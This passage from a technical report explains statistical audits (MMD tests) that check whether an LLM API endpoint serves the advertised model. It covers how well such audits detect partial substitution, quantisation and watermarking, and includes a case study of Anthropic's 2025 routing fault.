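The difference in average features between the mixture and P is e times the difference between Q′ and P, so the squared MMD is e²d. To keep R the same, the auditor has to multiply the number of completions per prompt by 1/e². Adding prompts instead is impractical, because R grows only in proportion to √m, so m would have to increase by a factor of 1/e⁴. If the provider changes 20 per cent of requests (e = 0.2), the auditor needs 25 times as many completions per prompt or 625 times as many prompts.

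In the next table, we assume that ten completions of each of 25 Wikipedia prompts are enough to detect a change that affects every request. The costs are based on Azure's price of $0.14 for 250 requests.

| Share of requests changed | Completions per prompt | Total requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 250 | $0.14 |
| 50% | 40 | 1,000 | $0.56 |
| 20% | 250 | 6,250 | $3.50 |
| 16% | 391 | 9,775 | $5.47 |
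| 0.8% | 156,250 | 3.9 million | $2,188 |

Cai and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, mixing completions from each original model with completions from its int8 version. They used 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token completions and a significance level of 0.05, and ran 100 simulations for each mixture. When 20 per cent of the completions came from the int8 version, the power fell to about 0.05, which is no better than guessing at that significance level.

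The rule predicts almost the same result. Gao and colleagues' test had a power of 1.00 against fully int8 versions of both models, which implies an R of at least 4. At 20 per cent, R falls to 4 per cent of its full value. If the full value is between 4 and 10, the predicted power is between 0.07 and 0.11, which is barely distinguishable from 0.05 with 100 simulations.

Cai and colleagues conclude that random substitution evades this kind of audit, which is true at the sample sizes they used. But if the provider substitutes a fifth of requests, the auditor can recover the lost power by collecting 25 times as many completions per prompt, which costs a few dollars for a model at these prices. The provider also saves only a fifth as much money as it would by substituting every request. When the substituted share, e, is very low, the provider has the advantage, because its savings fall in proportion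 to e while the auditor's costs rise with 1/e².

The e² formula applies when every request has the same chance of reaching the changed model. Changes concentrated in certain prompts or hours are easier to detect. If the provider always changes the answers to a fifth of the prompts and leaves the others alone, the average d falls by a factor of five instead of 25. If the provider uses the cheaper model for a fifth of the collection period, pooling all the completions reduces R to 4 per cent of its full value. Testing the affected hours separately reduces it only to 20 per cent, because those hours contain a fifth of the completions, all from the cheaper model. The auditor doesn't know in advance which hours to test, so they have to record the time of every request, try several windows and correct for the number of tests.

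### A routing fault at Anthropic

Traffic can also become mixed by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. At first the fault affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16 per cent, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) places in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

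Nobody has published the MMD between the two groups of servers, so the number of samples an audit would have needed is unknown. But if ten completions per prompt would have been enough to detect the difference if every completion had come from the affected servers, an audit would have needed about 390 per prompt in the worst hour and over 150,000 in the first weeks. An auditor who spread their requests over the whole of 31 August would have needed more than 390, because the average share of affected requests that day was below 16 per cent. Anthropic took weeks to find the cause. It says its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

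The share also depended on where the customer bought access. On Amazon Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. An audit of either service would almost certainly have passed, even while customers of Anthropic's own API were receiving altered output.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, far higher than the share of all requests that were misrouted. Sticky routing breaks the assumption that completions are independent. If an auditor collected all the completions in one long conversation, nearly all of them or none of them might come from the wrong servers. Starting a new conversation for every request reduces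 this risk, though routing could still depend on the customer's account.

A test of the whole distribution would have been the wrong tool for a second fault in the same period. A misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor can recognise such an answer on sight. If a share e of answers contains these characters, finding the first takes about 1/e requests on average, whereas a test of the whole distribution needs a number that grows with 1/e². Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

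Customers may also notice a decline that no API audit could find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products, including a lower default reasoning effort. The changes affected different users at different times, but none affected the API.

### A worked plan

Suppose an auditor has the published weights and wants to check an endpoint that returns only text. They want a 90 per cent chance of detecting an int8 version at a significance level of 0.05.

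They begin with a pilot on their own hardware, which requires no API requests. They choose 50 prompts that resemble their task and collect 100 completions of each from the trusted copy and 100 from a copy they have quantised to int8. They convert the completions to characters because the real audit will compare characters. The average estimate of the squared MMD between the two copies is, say, 0.5, so d ≈ 0.5. Gao and colleagues also used an average of 100 completions per prompt when measuring a distance rather than just testing for one.

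To measure the noise, the auditor repeatedly splits the trusted copy's completions at random into two groups of 50 per prompt and computes the discrepancy between the groups. Suppose the standard deviation over many splits is 0.04. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland and Deka, 2019) gives formulas for estimating the variance directly from a sample. The formulas include lower-order terms that an earlier estimator omits, which matter here because they account for all of the noise when P and Q are the same.

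The noise is inversely proportional to n, so with 50 prompts it is 0.04 × 50/n, or 2/n. A power of 0.9 at the 0.05 level takes an R of 1.64 + 1.28 ≈ 2.93. The auditor therefore needs

0.5 / (2/n) ≥ 2.93

which gives n ≥ 11.7, or 12 completions per prompt and 600 requests. With 25 prompts they would need 17 completions of each, or 425 requests in total, and with 100 prompts they would need nine, or 900 requests. They keep the 50 prompts for better coverage and raise n to 15, because the rule is optimistic and the pilot's estimate of d is uncertain. At the Azure price, the 750 requests would cost $0.42.

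If a provider serves int8 for half of its requests, the signal falls to a quarter, so an auditor who also wants to detect this has to raise n to 47. That takes 2,350 requests and costs about $1.30.

The pilot may show that some prompts are far more sensitive to int8 than others. The auditor can drop the least sensitive ones without invalidating the test, as long as they do so before looking at the endpoint's completions. But the prompts that scored highest in the pilot probably did so partly by luck, so the auditor should estimate d again with new completions. A set chosen for its sensitivity to int8 may also be less sensitive to other changes, and it no longer represents the original task.

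Before sending any requests to the API, the auditor simulates the complete procedure, including the shuffling within prompts and any rule for accepting two references, with the int8 copy in place of the endpoint. If the true power is 0.9, 300 runs will usually give an estimate between 0.87 and 0.93. If the estimate is 0.8, the auditor raises n and runs the simulation again. They then repeat the simulation with the trusted copy in place of the endpoint to check the false positive rate.

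An auditor of a closed model can't make a quantised copy for the pilot, but could measure the distance between two versions that the developer offers under different names and use some fraction of it as the smallest change worth detecting. That fraction is a matter of judgement, but a lower one requires more completions, since halving d doubles the number needed per prompt.

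## Detecting quantisation

Rounding a model's weights changes its text only when it changes which words the model chooses. How often this happens depends on the format, the model and the prompts, so an audit that easily detects a 4-bit copy of one model may miss an 8-bit copy of another.

### From rounded weights to changed probabilities

An int8 model stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and a weight of 0.4168 becomes 42 × 0.01 = 0.42. With 4 bits and evenly spaced levels from −7 to 7, the scale is about 0.1814 and the same weight becomes 2 × 0.1814 ≈ 0.363, so the rounding error is about 17 times as large.

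Other formats space their levels differently. The 16 levels of nf4 are closest together near zero, where most weights are. In fp8, a floating-point format, the gaps between levels widen as the numbers get larger, so rounding in the usual version changes all but the smallest weights by at most about 6 per cent. The newer NVFP4 and MXFP4 formats use 4-bit floating-point numbers. Each block of 16 weights (NVFP4) or 32 weights (MXFP4) has its own scale, so one very large weight affects the precision of only the others in its block. GPTQ and AWQ are methods that use sample text to find the 4-bit roundings that do the least harm.

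To compute a logit, the model sums many products of weights and activations, and each rounded weight adds a small error. Some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, the error in a sum of 4,096 products is about 64 times a typical single error, rather than 4,096 times. The remaining error passes through the later layers and shifts the logits slightly.

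Only differences between logits matter to the softmax function. Suppose two tokens are plausible and the gap between their logits is Δ. The first token then has probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), and if rounding changes the gap by a small amount δ, p changes by about

p(1 − p)δ

This is 0.25δ when the tokens are tied and 0.0099δ when p is 0.99. The same shift in the logits therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much at a tie as when the model is nearly certain.

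Quantisation makes large shifts in a model's logits much more frequent, though they remain uncommon. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compared logits with those of a full-precision reference and counted how often the distance exceeded a fixed threshold. For Llama 3, this happened in 0.017 per cent of cases with ordinary bf16 arithmetic and in 1.7 per cent with fp8. For Qwen3, the shares were 0.17 and 4.8 per cent.

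### A near-tie and its effect on the MMD

Suppose the original model chooses between "film" and "movie" as the next word, with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. The logit gap is ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08. If quantisation lowers the gap by 0.2, to −0.12, the probabilities become 0.47 and 0.53. The model would then always write "movie" instead of "film" under greedy decoding, but under sampling it would write "film" only about five fewer times in a hundred.

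To find what this position adds to the squared Hamming MMD, the auditor needs the probability that two completions have the same word there:

- two from the original: 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008
- two from the quantised model: 0.47² + 0.53² = 0.5018
- one from each: 0.52 × 0.47 + 0.48 × 0.53 = 0.4988

The contribution is 0.5008 + 0.5018 − 2 × 0.4988 = 0.005, which equals the sum of the squared changes in the two frequencies, 0.05² + 0.05². If the original had given "film" a probability of 0.99, the same logit shift would have lowered it only to 0.988, and the contribution would have been about 0.00001, or 500 times smaller.

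Even the near-tie is hard to detect by itself. If each of 25 prompts had one such position and no other difference, an audit would need about 140 completions per prompt to reach a power of 0.8, by the approximate rule in the previous section. An audit with ten completions per prompt can succeed only if the completions contain many near-ties or if rounding shifts some near-ties much further than in this example.

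### How an early difference spreads

Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a change in one word affects the rest of the completion. In the simplest case, "film" always leads to one continuation and "movie" to another, and the two continuations differ at every position. The token frequencies then shift by 0.05 at all 50 positions, and the squared MMD rises from 0.005 to 0.25.

This makes the discrepancy 50 times larger but no easier to detect, because the noise also grows by a factor of 50. Two completions now match at all 50 positions or at none, so the later positions add no information beyond the first.

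New near-ties add less information once the completions have diverged. Suppose each continuation soon reaches another near-tie, between words that the other continuation never uses. About half the completions follow each continuation, so each word's frequency changes by about 0.025 instead of 0.05. The four words together contribute 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025, half as much as the first near-tie. Each further split halves the contribution again. This may be why the Hamming test's power did not grow with completion length in Gao and colleagues' simulations.

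Quantisation can make individual answers better or worse, so benchmark averages hide many of the changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same questions. The share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was typically about five times the difference in their accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

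Two 4-bit versions of the same model can also differ from each other. Singh quantised Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and with AWQ and gave both versions 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7 per cent of the problems one version was right and the other was wrong. An auditor who makes a 4-bit copy to estimate power may therefore be testing a different version from the one the provider uses.

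### Power by model and format

Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia simulations give the most complete measurements of the Hamming test's power. The simulations compared altered models with fp32 at a significance level of 0.05. The table gives the average power over ten sets of 25 prompts, with 50-token completions, a temperature of 1 and an average of ten completions per prompt. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on characters for five of the eight models.

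| Model | nf4, tokens | nf4, characters | int8, tokens | int8, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.99 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.63 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.12 | – | 0.06 | – |

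With tokens, the test detected nf4 at least 89 per cent of the time for six of the eight models. Its power against int8 was much less consistent, at 1.00 for both 70B models but no better than the false positive rate for Gemma-2 9B. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B are the same size and come from the same developer, yet the power was 0.79 for one and 0.08 for the other. An auditor therefore cannot infer the power for one model from the result for a similar one.

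Gao and colleagues do not explain why Gemma-2 is so hard to test. It may put more probability on its top token than the other models do, and so have fewer near-ties. The test also had less power against a watermarked Gemma-2 than against any other watermarked model. This fits the explanation, because a watermark, like quantisation, has little effect where only one token is likely.

Some of the high detection rates for nf4 may be misleading. The nf4 copies of both 8B Llama models scored 0.00 on HumanEval, and the Llama-3.1 copy produced nonsense such as a single word followed by a row of exclamation marks. Working 4-bit models usually lose only a few points on this benchmark, so these copies were probably faulty. That could explain why the test detected the Llama-3.1 8B copy every time, even when it compared characters.

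The Llama-3 8B copy seems to have worked better on Wikipedia, since the test detected it only about half the time on English prompts. Its figure of 0.93 is probably a better guide to how well the test detects a working nf4 model. Wang and colleagues' Hamming test offers some independent support because it rejected both of their 4-bit models, though it used larger samples.

Llama 3 was released in bf16, so the test's low power against fp16 is unsurprising. A number in bf16 has 8 significant bits, while fp16 allows 11, so converting the weights to fp16 leaves nearly all of them unchanged. The two versions differ mostly in how they round intermediate results.

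Under the stricter rules of the commercial audit, the test rejected local int8 copies at these rates:

- Llama-3 8B: 0.00
- Llama-3.1 8B: 0.12
- Llama-3 70B: 1.00
- Llama-3.1 70B: 0.92

The test rejected the nf4 copies every time, though the faulty builds may again have made them easier to detect. A provider serving either 8B model in int8 would probably have passed.

### The effect of the prompt set

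The choice of prompts can affect detection as much as the quantisation format does. Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on different prompt sets, comparing tokens and holding the average at ten completions per prompt.

| Prompts | nf4 | int8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, French | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia, Spanish | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia, German | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia, Russian | 0.71 | 0.24 |
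| Wikipedia, English | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia, all five languages | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia and UltraChat | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia, UltraChat and HumanEval | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The French and Spanish prompts seem to be especially sensitive to quantisation. They are not simply easier to test with, because the power against a watermark was at least 0.98 in every language.

The French and Spanish prompts may account for most of the power of the mixed-language sets, which contain about ten of them out of 25. A power of 0.79 implies a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.4. If the change were detectable only on French and Spanish prompts, a set of 25 such prompts would have 2.5 times the signal and a ratio of about 6, which is consistent with the measured power of 1.00. This would also explain why power varied between mixed sets, since some would have had more French and Spanish prompts than others.

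Nobody has established why these two languages are so sensitive. The instruction to continue the paragraph was in English, so the model may have been almost equally likely to answer in English or in the language of the snippet. If so, a small shift at the first token would change the language of the whole completion. An auditor who found such a pattern could check this explanation by sorting the completions with the witness function and reading the most extreme ones.

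Gao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how creative a task was and how hard it was to detect quantisation, although they had expected creative tasks to be harder because the completions vary more. Sets that mixed several tasks were not consistently harder either. However, adding UltraChat prompts to the Wikipedia ones reduced the power against int8 from 0.79 to 0.10, so insensitive prompts can hide the effect of sensitive ones. A pilot with a quantised copy is the only dependable way to find out which prompts are sensitive.

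### Why Cai and colleagues found so little power

Cai and colleagues report a much worse result for smaller models. The Hamming test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every completion came from the quantised model.

They used the same design as the experiment above, and their completions probably came from the dataset that Gao and colleagues released. They do not name the smaller models or give the number of completions per prompt. But their quantised versions were int8, and Gao and colleagues' own results for small models against int8 are nearly as low.

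Of the three small Llama and Mistral models, only Llama-3 8B was clearly above 0.2 on both tokens and characters. It could easily fall below 0.2 on a set with few French and Spanish prompts. The permutation test that Cai and colleagues used is unlikely to be the cause, since its power is similar to the simulation method's.

The two papers therefore agree more than they seem to. The test had low power against int8 on small models with small samples, but it usually detected 4-bit models. Larger samples would also raise its power against int8 wherever int8 changes the text at all.

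Cai and colleagues also tried to recognise quantised models with text classifiers. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 UltraChat answers from each model version, generated at a temperature of 0.6. They compared fp8 and int8 versions of four models with the originals, and every classifier's accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. An equality test could still succeed, because a classifier has to identify the source of a single answer, whereas the MMD test can combine slight differences in frequency across hundreds of completions of the same prompts.

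However, another classifier result raises doubts about the perfect detection of the 70B models. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) trained a simple classifier on short runs of characters from Gao and colleagues' dataset. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random completion from one model above one from the other, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3 70B, the AUROC was 0.99 between int8 and fp16, and 1.00 between nf4 and fp16. For the 8B model, both AUROCs were at most 0.53.

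If a simple classifier can recognise nearly every int8 completion, the model has changed more than it normally would from 8-bit rounding. Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not recognise int8 text from a 70B Llama model at all. Their experiments used different prompts and a lower temperature, which may explain part of the difference in results, but the int8 copies in Gao and colleagues' dataset may also have been unusually far from the originals. The test may therefore not detect every int8 version of a large model.

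### Asking for random strings

If near-ties reveal quantisation, a prompt that produces many of them should make a better test. Zhang and colleagues built an audit called IRIS that asks the model for random output, such as a string of 16 bits or a number from a range of 100. No single answer is correct, so the output depends heavily on the model's exact probabilities. IRIS uses a classifier rather than the MMD. It computes statistics for each answer, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are, and flags answers that are atypical of the reference.

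One experiment compared a 4-bit version of Qwen3 0.6B with the fp16 original, using a threshold set so that IRIS would flag about 5 per cent of genuine answers. When the prompt asked for 16 random bits, IRIS flagged 42 per cent of the 4-bit model's answers. When it asked for a single number, IRIS flagged only 6 per cent. Without the statistics that depended on length or formatting, these shares fell to 37 per cent and zero respectively. IRIS flagged at most 3 per cent of the answers from a second run of the fp16 model, used as a control.

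The prompts give different results because their answers differ in entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Models are poor at generating random numbers. In a separate experiment, 120 requests to a local copy of Qwen3-8B for a number produced only three distinct answers, while 120 requests for 16 bits produced 42. When a model nearly always returns the same number, a small shift in the logits rarely changes the answer. A 16-bit string is more likely to change because the shift can alter any of its 16 bits.

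An MMD auditor could use the same kind of prompt. If all 16 bits were independent near-ties like "film" and "movie", the squared Hamming MMD would be 16 × 0.005 = 0.08, while the noise would be only four times that of a single near-tie, so the auditor would need a quarter as many completions. But such prompts don't resemble ordinary tasks, so a dishonest provider could easily recognise them.

The 4-bit versions of larger Qwen3 models were easier to detect. With 16-bit strings and no length or format statistics, IRIS flagged 35 per cent of answers at 0.6 billion parameters, 74 per cent at 1.7 billion and all of them at 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more distinctive probabilities, which rounding disturbs more visibly. But it would be surprising if rounding alone made every answer recognisable. The two 4-billion-parameter versions may also have differed in some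 other setting, and the fp16 control is reported only for the smallest model.

### fp8 and current models

Many providers now serve models in fp8, a format that Gao and colleagues did not simulate. fp8 usually has little effect on quality. *Sable* (2026) simulated 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B in which both weights and activations were rounded. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, rose by 0.7 per cent with fp8 and 1.6 per cent with int8. fp8 lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K by at most 0.2 points.

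These figures allow a rough guess at the sample size. A small random shift in probabilities raises both log perplexity and squared MMD roughly in proportion to the square of the shift. On that basis, the squared MMD for fp8 would be a little under half that for int8, so the auditor would need about 2.3 times as many completions per prompt to detect fp8. This estimate compares one fp8 method with one int8 method on a single model, and the ratio could differ for other methods or models.

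Tests on live endpoints provide more recent data but rarely isolate the effect of precision. Zhang and colleagues used random strings to compare providers of the same model on OpenRouter, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. For Llama-3.3 70B, they could not distinguish a bf16 endpoint from an fp16 one, but they could distinguish DeepInfra's fp8 endpoint from Novita's bf16 endpoint, with an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC was nearly the same, 0.67, between DeepInfra and Together, which both advertised fp8. For Mistral Nemo, the AUROC between two endpoints that both advertised fp8 was 1.00. The providers' software or settings must therefore account for some of these differences.

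Results for DeepSeek-V3 are somewhat stronger evidence about 4-bit formats. The AUROC was 0.97 between DeepInfra's fp4 endpoint and Novita's fp8 endpoint, but only 0.67 between Novita's endpoint and that of StreamLake, which did not state its precision. However, the fp4 endpoint also ran on another company's software, which may have contributed to the difference. For the later DeepSeek-V3.2, the AUROC between an fp4 and an fp8 endpoint was only 0.67, even with eight answers combined.

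A label can also suggest the wrong cause. *Token Arena* compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b with one that Cerebras advertised as bf16. On its similarity score, 13 endpoints in the bf16 group averaged 99.7 and six with labels such as FP8 or Turbo averaged 92.1. The six also scored nine points lower on the 2025 AIME. But OpenAI released most of this model's weights in 4 bits, so storing them in fp8 should lose little, and fp8 rarely lowers a benchmark score by nine points. The six endpoints evidently behave differently, but a lower reasoning level or another setting is at least as plausible a cause as fp8.

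In a better-controlled comparison, *HindsightBench* (2026) ran the same Qwen3.6-27B weights in three formats. The benchmark tests whether a model's decisions about past situations reflect knowledge of what happened later. One effect was 19.3 percentage points in fp8, 17.2 in 4-bit AWQ and 5.6 in bf16, while two other measures stayed stable. The confidence intervals for fp8 and bf16 overlap slightly, so this is modest evidence that fp8 can change a model's behaviour on a particular task.

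Providers can also leave the weights alone and quantise the KV cache, where a model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that, in one model, fp8 weights changed average accuracy by only 0.04 points, while an fp8 cache with the original weights lowered it by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) examined a 27-billion-parameter model with weights and activations in NVFP4. Adding an fp8 cache raised its perplexity by about 4 per cent on 32,000-token texts, though better scaling removed most of the increase. An audit with one-sentence prompts and 50-token completions puts very little in the cache, so an auditor who suspects this change should include long prompts.

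Some recent audits deliberately accept fp8. *API-TAIL*, which tests endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, counts providers that advertise bf16, fp16 or fp8 as honest and analyses 4-bit endpoints separately. Its null hypothesis also allows for different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. When calibrated to accept all of these, the Hamming test had no power against an endpoint that answered 10 per cent of requests with a different model. In a separate check on Qwen, with ten completions per prompt, its power was still zero at 25 per cent. With such a broad null hypothesis, the test would have little chance of detecting a partial switch to a quantised version, which is usually much closer to the original than another model is.

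### Which formats an auditor can expect to detect

An auditor is most likely to detect quantisation when a model released in 16 bits is served in 4 bits. Ten completions per prompt are often enough if the API returns tokens, and about 50 are safer if it returns only text. Gemma-2 9B is a clear exception. Newer 4-bit methods that preserve the original model more closely may also be harder to detect than nf4.

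Detection of int8 is unreliable on models of around 8 billion parameters unless the auditor has found sensitive prompts or can collect many more completions. Detection is much more reliable on 70B models, but nearly all of those results come from one set of int8 copies. For fp8, none of these studies measures the Hamming test's power against an otherwise identical copy of a current model. That power would probably often be lower than for int8, because fp8 changes perplexity only slightly. An auditor who cares about fp8 should make an fp8 copy, with rounded activations if the provider is likely to use them, and measure the power before relying on a pass. The test will usually miss a change from fp32 to fp16, but most auditors would accept that change.

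## Detecting watermarking

A watermark usually shifts a model's token probabilities much more than rounding its weights does. An auditor can detect the shift without the provider's secret key, as long as the shift is the same across repeated completions of a prompt. Some watermarks shift the probabilities the same way every time, while others vary the shift so that it cancels out over many completions.

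### How a green-list watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and others proposed the green-list watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), and Gao and colleagues used it for the watermarked copies in their simulations. To choose each token, the provider's software takes four steps:

1. It combines the previous token with the secret key to make a seed for a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
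3. It adds a fixed bias to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples a token as usual.

Gao and colleagues used a bias of 2.5, which multiplies a green token's weight in the softmax by e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. If the green tokens have a total probability of g without the watermark, with it they have

12.2g / (12.2g + 1 − g)

so a total of one half becomes 12.2/13.2 ≈ 0.92.

In the four-word example from the first section, suppose that "the" and "your" are green after the word "for". Their total probability rises from 0.48 to 0.92, with "the" going from 0.33 to 0.63 and "your" from 0.15 to 0.29. The probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.07, and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.01.

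Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of m tokens contains about γm green tokens. The detection test, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states it, is

z = (green tokens − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

For example, if half the vocabulary is green and 40 of 50 tokens are green, z is (40 − 25)/3.54 ≈ 4.2, which is very unlikely in unwatermarked text.

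A larger bias makes this test stronger but distorts the text more. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, measured both effects. With a bias of 2, the key holder detected 98 per cent of texts of about 500 tokens, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, but the perplexity of the model's summaries rose from 6.39 to 8.37. With a bias of 0.5, perplexity rose only to 6.52, but the key holder detected just 61 per cent of texts.

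A small bias also makes the watermark harder for an auditor to find. A bias of 0.5 raises the total probability of the green tokens from one half to 0.62 instead of 0.92. The squared shift is about 12 times smaller, so the auditor needs about 12 times as many completions per prompt.

### Why the bias does not average out

When an auditor repeats a prompt, the first token of every completion follows the prompt's final token. If the key also stays the same, every completion's first token is chosen using the same green list. In the example, "the" would come first in about 63 of 100 completions, compared with 33 from the trusted copy. The auditor can detect this difference without knowing which tokens are green.

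The first position adds the sum of the squared changes in frequency, about 0.25 here, to the squared Hamming MMD. That is 50 times the 0.005 from the near-tie between "film" and "movie" in the previous section. Another prompt may put "the" on the red list, but the two shifts don't cancel, because the auditor compares completions only within each prompt and squares the differences before adding them.

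At later positions, the green list depends on the preceding token, so completions that begin with "all" and those that begin with "the" use different lists for their second token. One list may raise a word's probability while the other lowers it, so some of the shift cancels out in the overall frequencies. The signal should therefore be strongest at the start of a completion and wherever many completions share the same preceding token.

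Some versions of the watermark use the last three or four tokens, instead of only the last one, to choose the green list. Completions then share a green list less often, which probably makes the watermark harder to detect after the first few tokens. Gao and colleagues used one preceding token, so their results may overstate the test's power against these versions.

### Power against a green-list watermark

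The next table gives the Hamming test's average power in the Wikipedia simulations from the previous section, with an average of ten completions per prompt.

| Model | Power, tokens | Power, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | – |
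| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | – |

The power is always above the false positive rate, whereas for int8 it fell almost to that rate on some models. Still, several of these values are surprisingly low, given how far the bias shifts the probabilities when two words are almost equally likely. Cancellation at later positions may partly explain this. The bias also has little effect when both plausible words are on the same list, or when the model is almost certain of the next word.

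More samples should solve the problem. By the approximate rule for power, reaching a power of 0.8 would take about 17 completions per prompt for Gemma-2 with tokens and about 28 for Mistral with characters.

Prompt choice seems to matter less for detecting watermarking than for detecting quantisation. Gao and colleagues tried ten kinds of prompt set on Llama-3 8B, comparing tokens. The test's power ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 against the watermark and from 0.04 to 1.00 against int8 quantisation. This makes sense because the watermarking software adds its bias at every step, whatever the subject of the prompt.

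However, most of those values are close to 1, which leaves little room for prompts to make a difference. The results vary much more under the stricter rules of the commercial audit:

| Watermarked copy | Wikipedia | HumanEval | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

For both models, the test did best on HumanEval. Length alone cannot explain this, because HumanEval completions were longer than Wikipedia's but only as long as UltraChat's. Code may help because it is less varied than prose, so more completions share the same preceding token.

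After the correction for three prompt sets, the overall rejection rates were 0.12 for Llama-3 8B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1 8B. Both are below the audit's threshold of 0.5, so both watermarked copies would have passed. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint had no watermark.

### Distortion-free watermarks

A provider can avoid the loss of quality by using a distortion-free watermark. A single completion then has exactly the same distribution as one without the watermark, when averaged over the secret key. A green-list watermark, however, tends to make unlikely words more common even after averaging over all possible lists.

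In 2022, Scott Aaronson proposed the first distortion-free watermark, which uses Gumbel sampling. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to generate a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
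| your | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

With these numbers, the software picks "the". If the numbers were truly random, it would pick each token with exactly its original probability. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) explains how the key holder detects the watermark by recalculating the numbers for a text's tokens, without the model. The numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary text but tend to be high in watermarked text. The paper also replaces Aaronson's test with one that in theory needs less text.

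Rohith Kuditipudi and others designed a watermarking scheme with a fixed list of secret random numbers. For each completion, the model starts at a random place in the list and uses the numbers in sequence to choose tokens.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a tournament between them, with scores that depend on the key. Suppose "film" and "movie" each have a probability of 0.5, the software draws two candidates, and the key gives "film" the higher score. "Film" then wins unless both candidates are "movie", so its probability rises to 0.75. Under another key, "movie" might score higher, and each word's average probability over keys remains 0.5.

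Even a company without access to the model's probabilities could add such a watermark. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) cites a method by Bahri and Wieting that needs only sampled text, so a reseller could watermark a model it accesses through someone else's API.

### Why repeated completions can still reveal them

If the auditor sends each prompt only once, every prompt provides a new context, so the Gumbel scheme generates new numbers each time. These numbers behave like random draws, so anyone without the key can find almost no sign of the watermark in the completions.

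Repeating a prompt changes this, because under one key the Gumbel scheme generates the same numbers for the first token every time and so picks the same token. That token then leads to the same second token, and so on to the end. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, point out that a user who asked for a new answer could get the old one again. An auditor who requested ten completions at a temperature of 1 could see that they were identical without running a statistical test.

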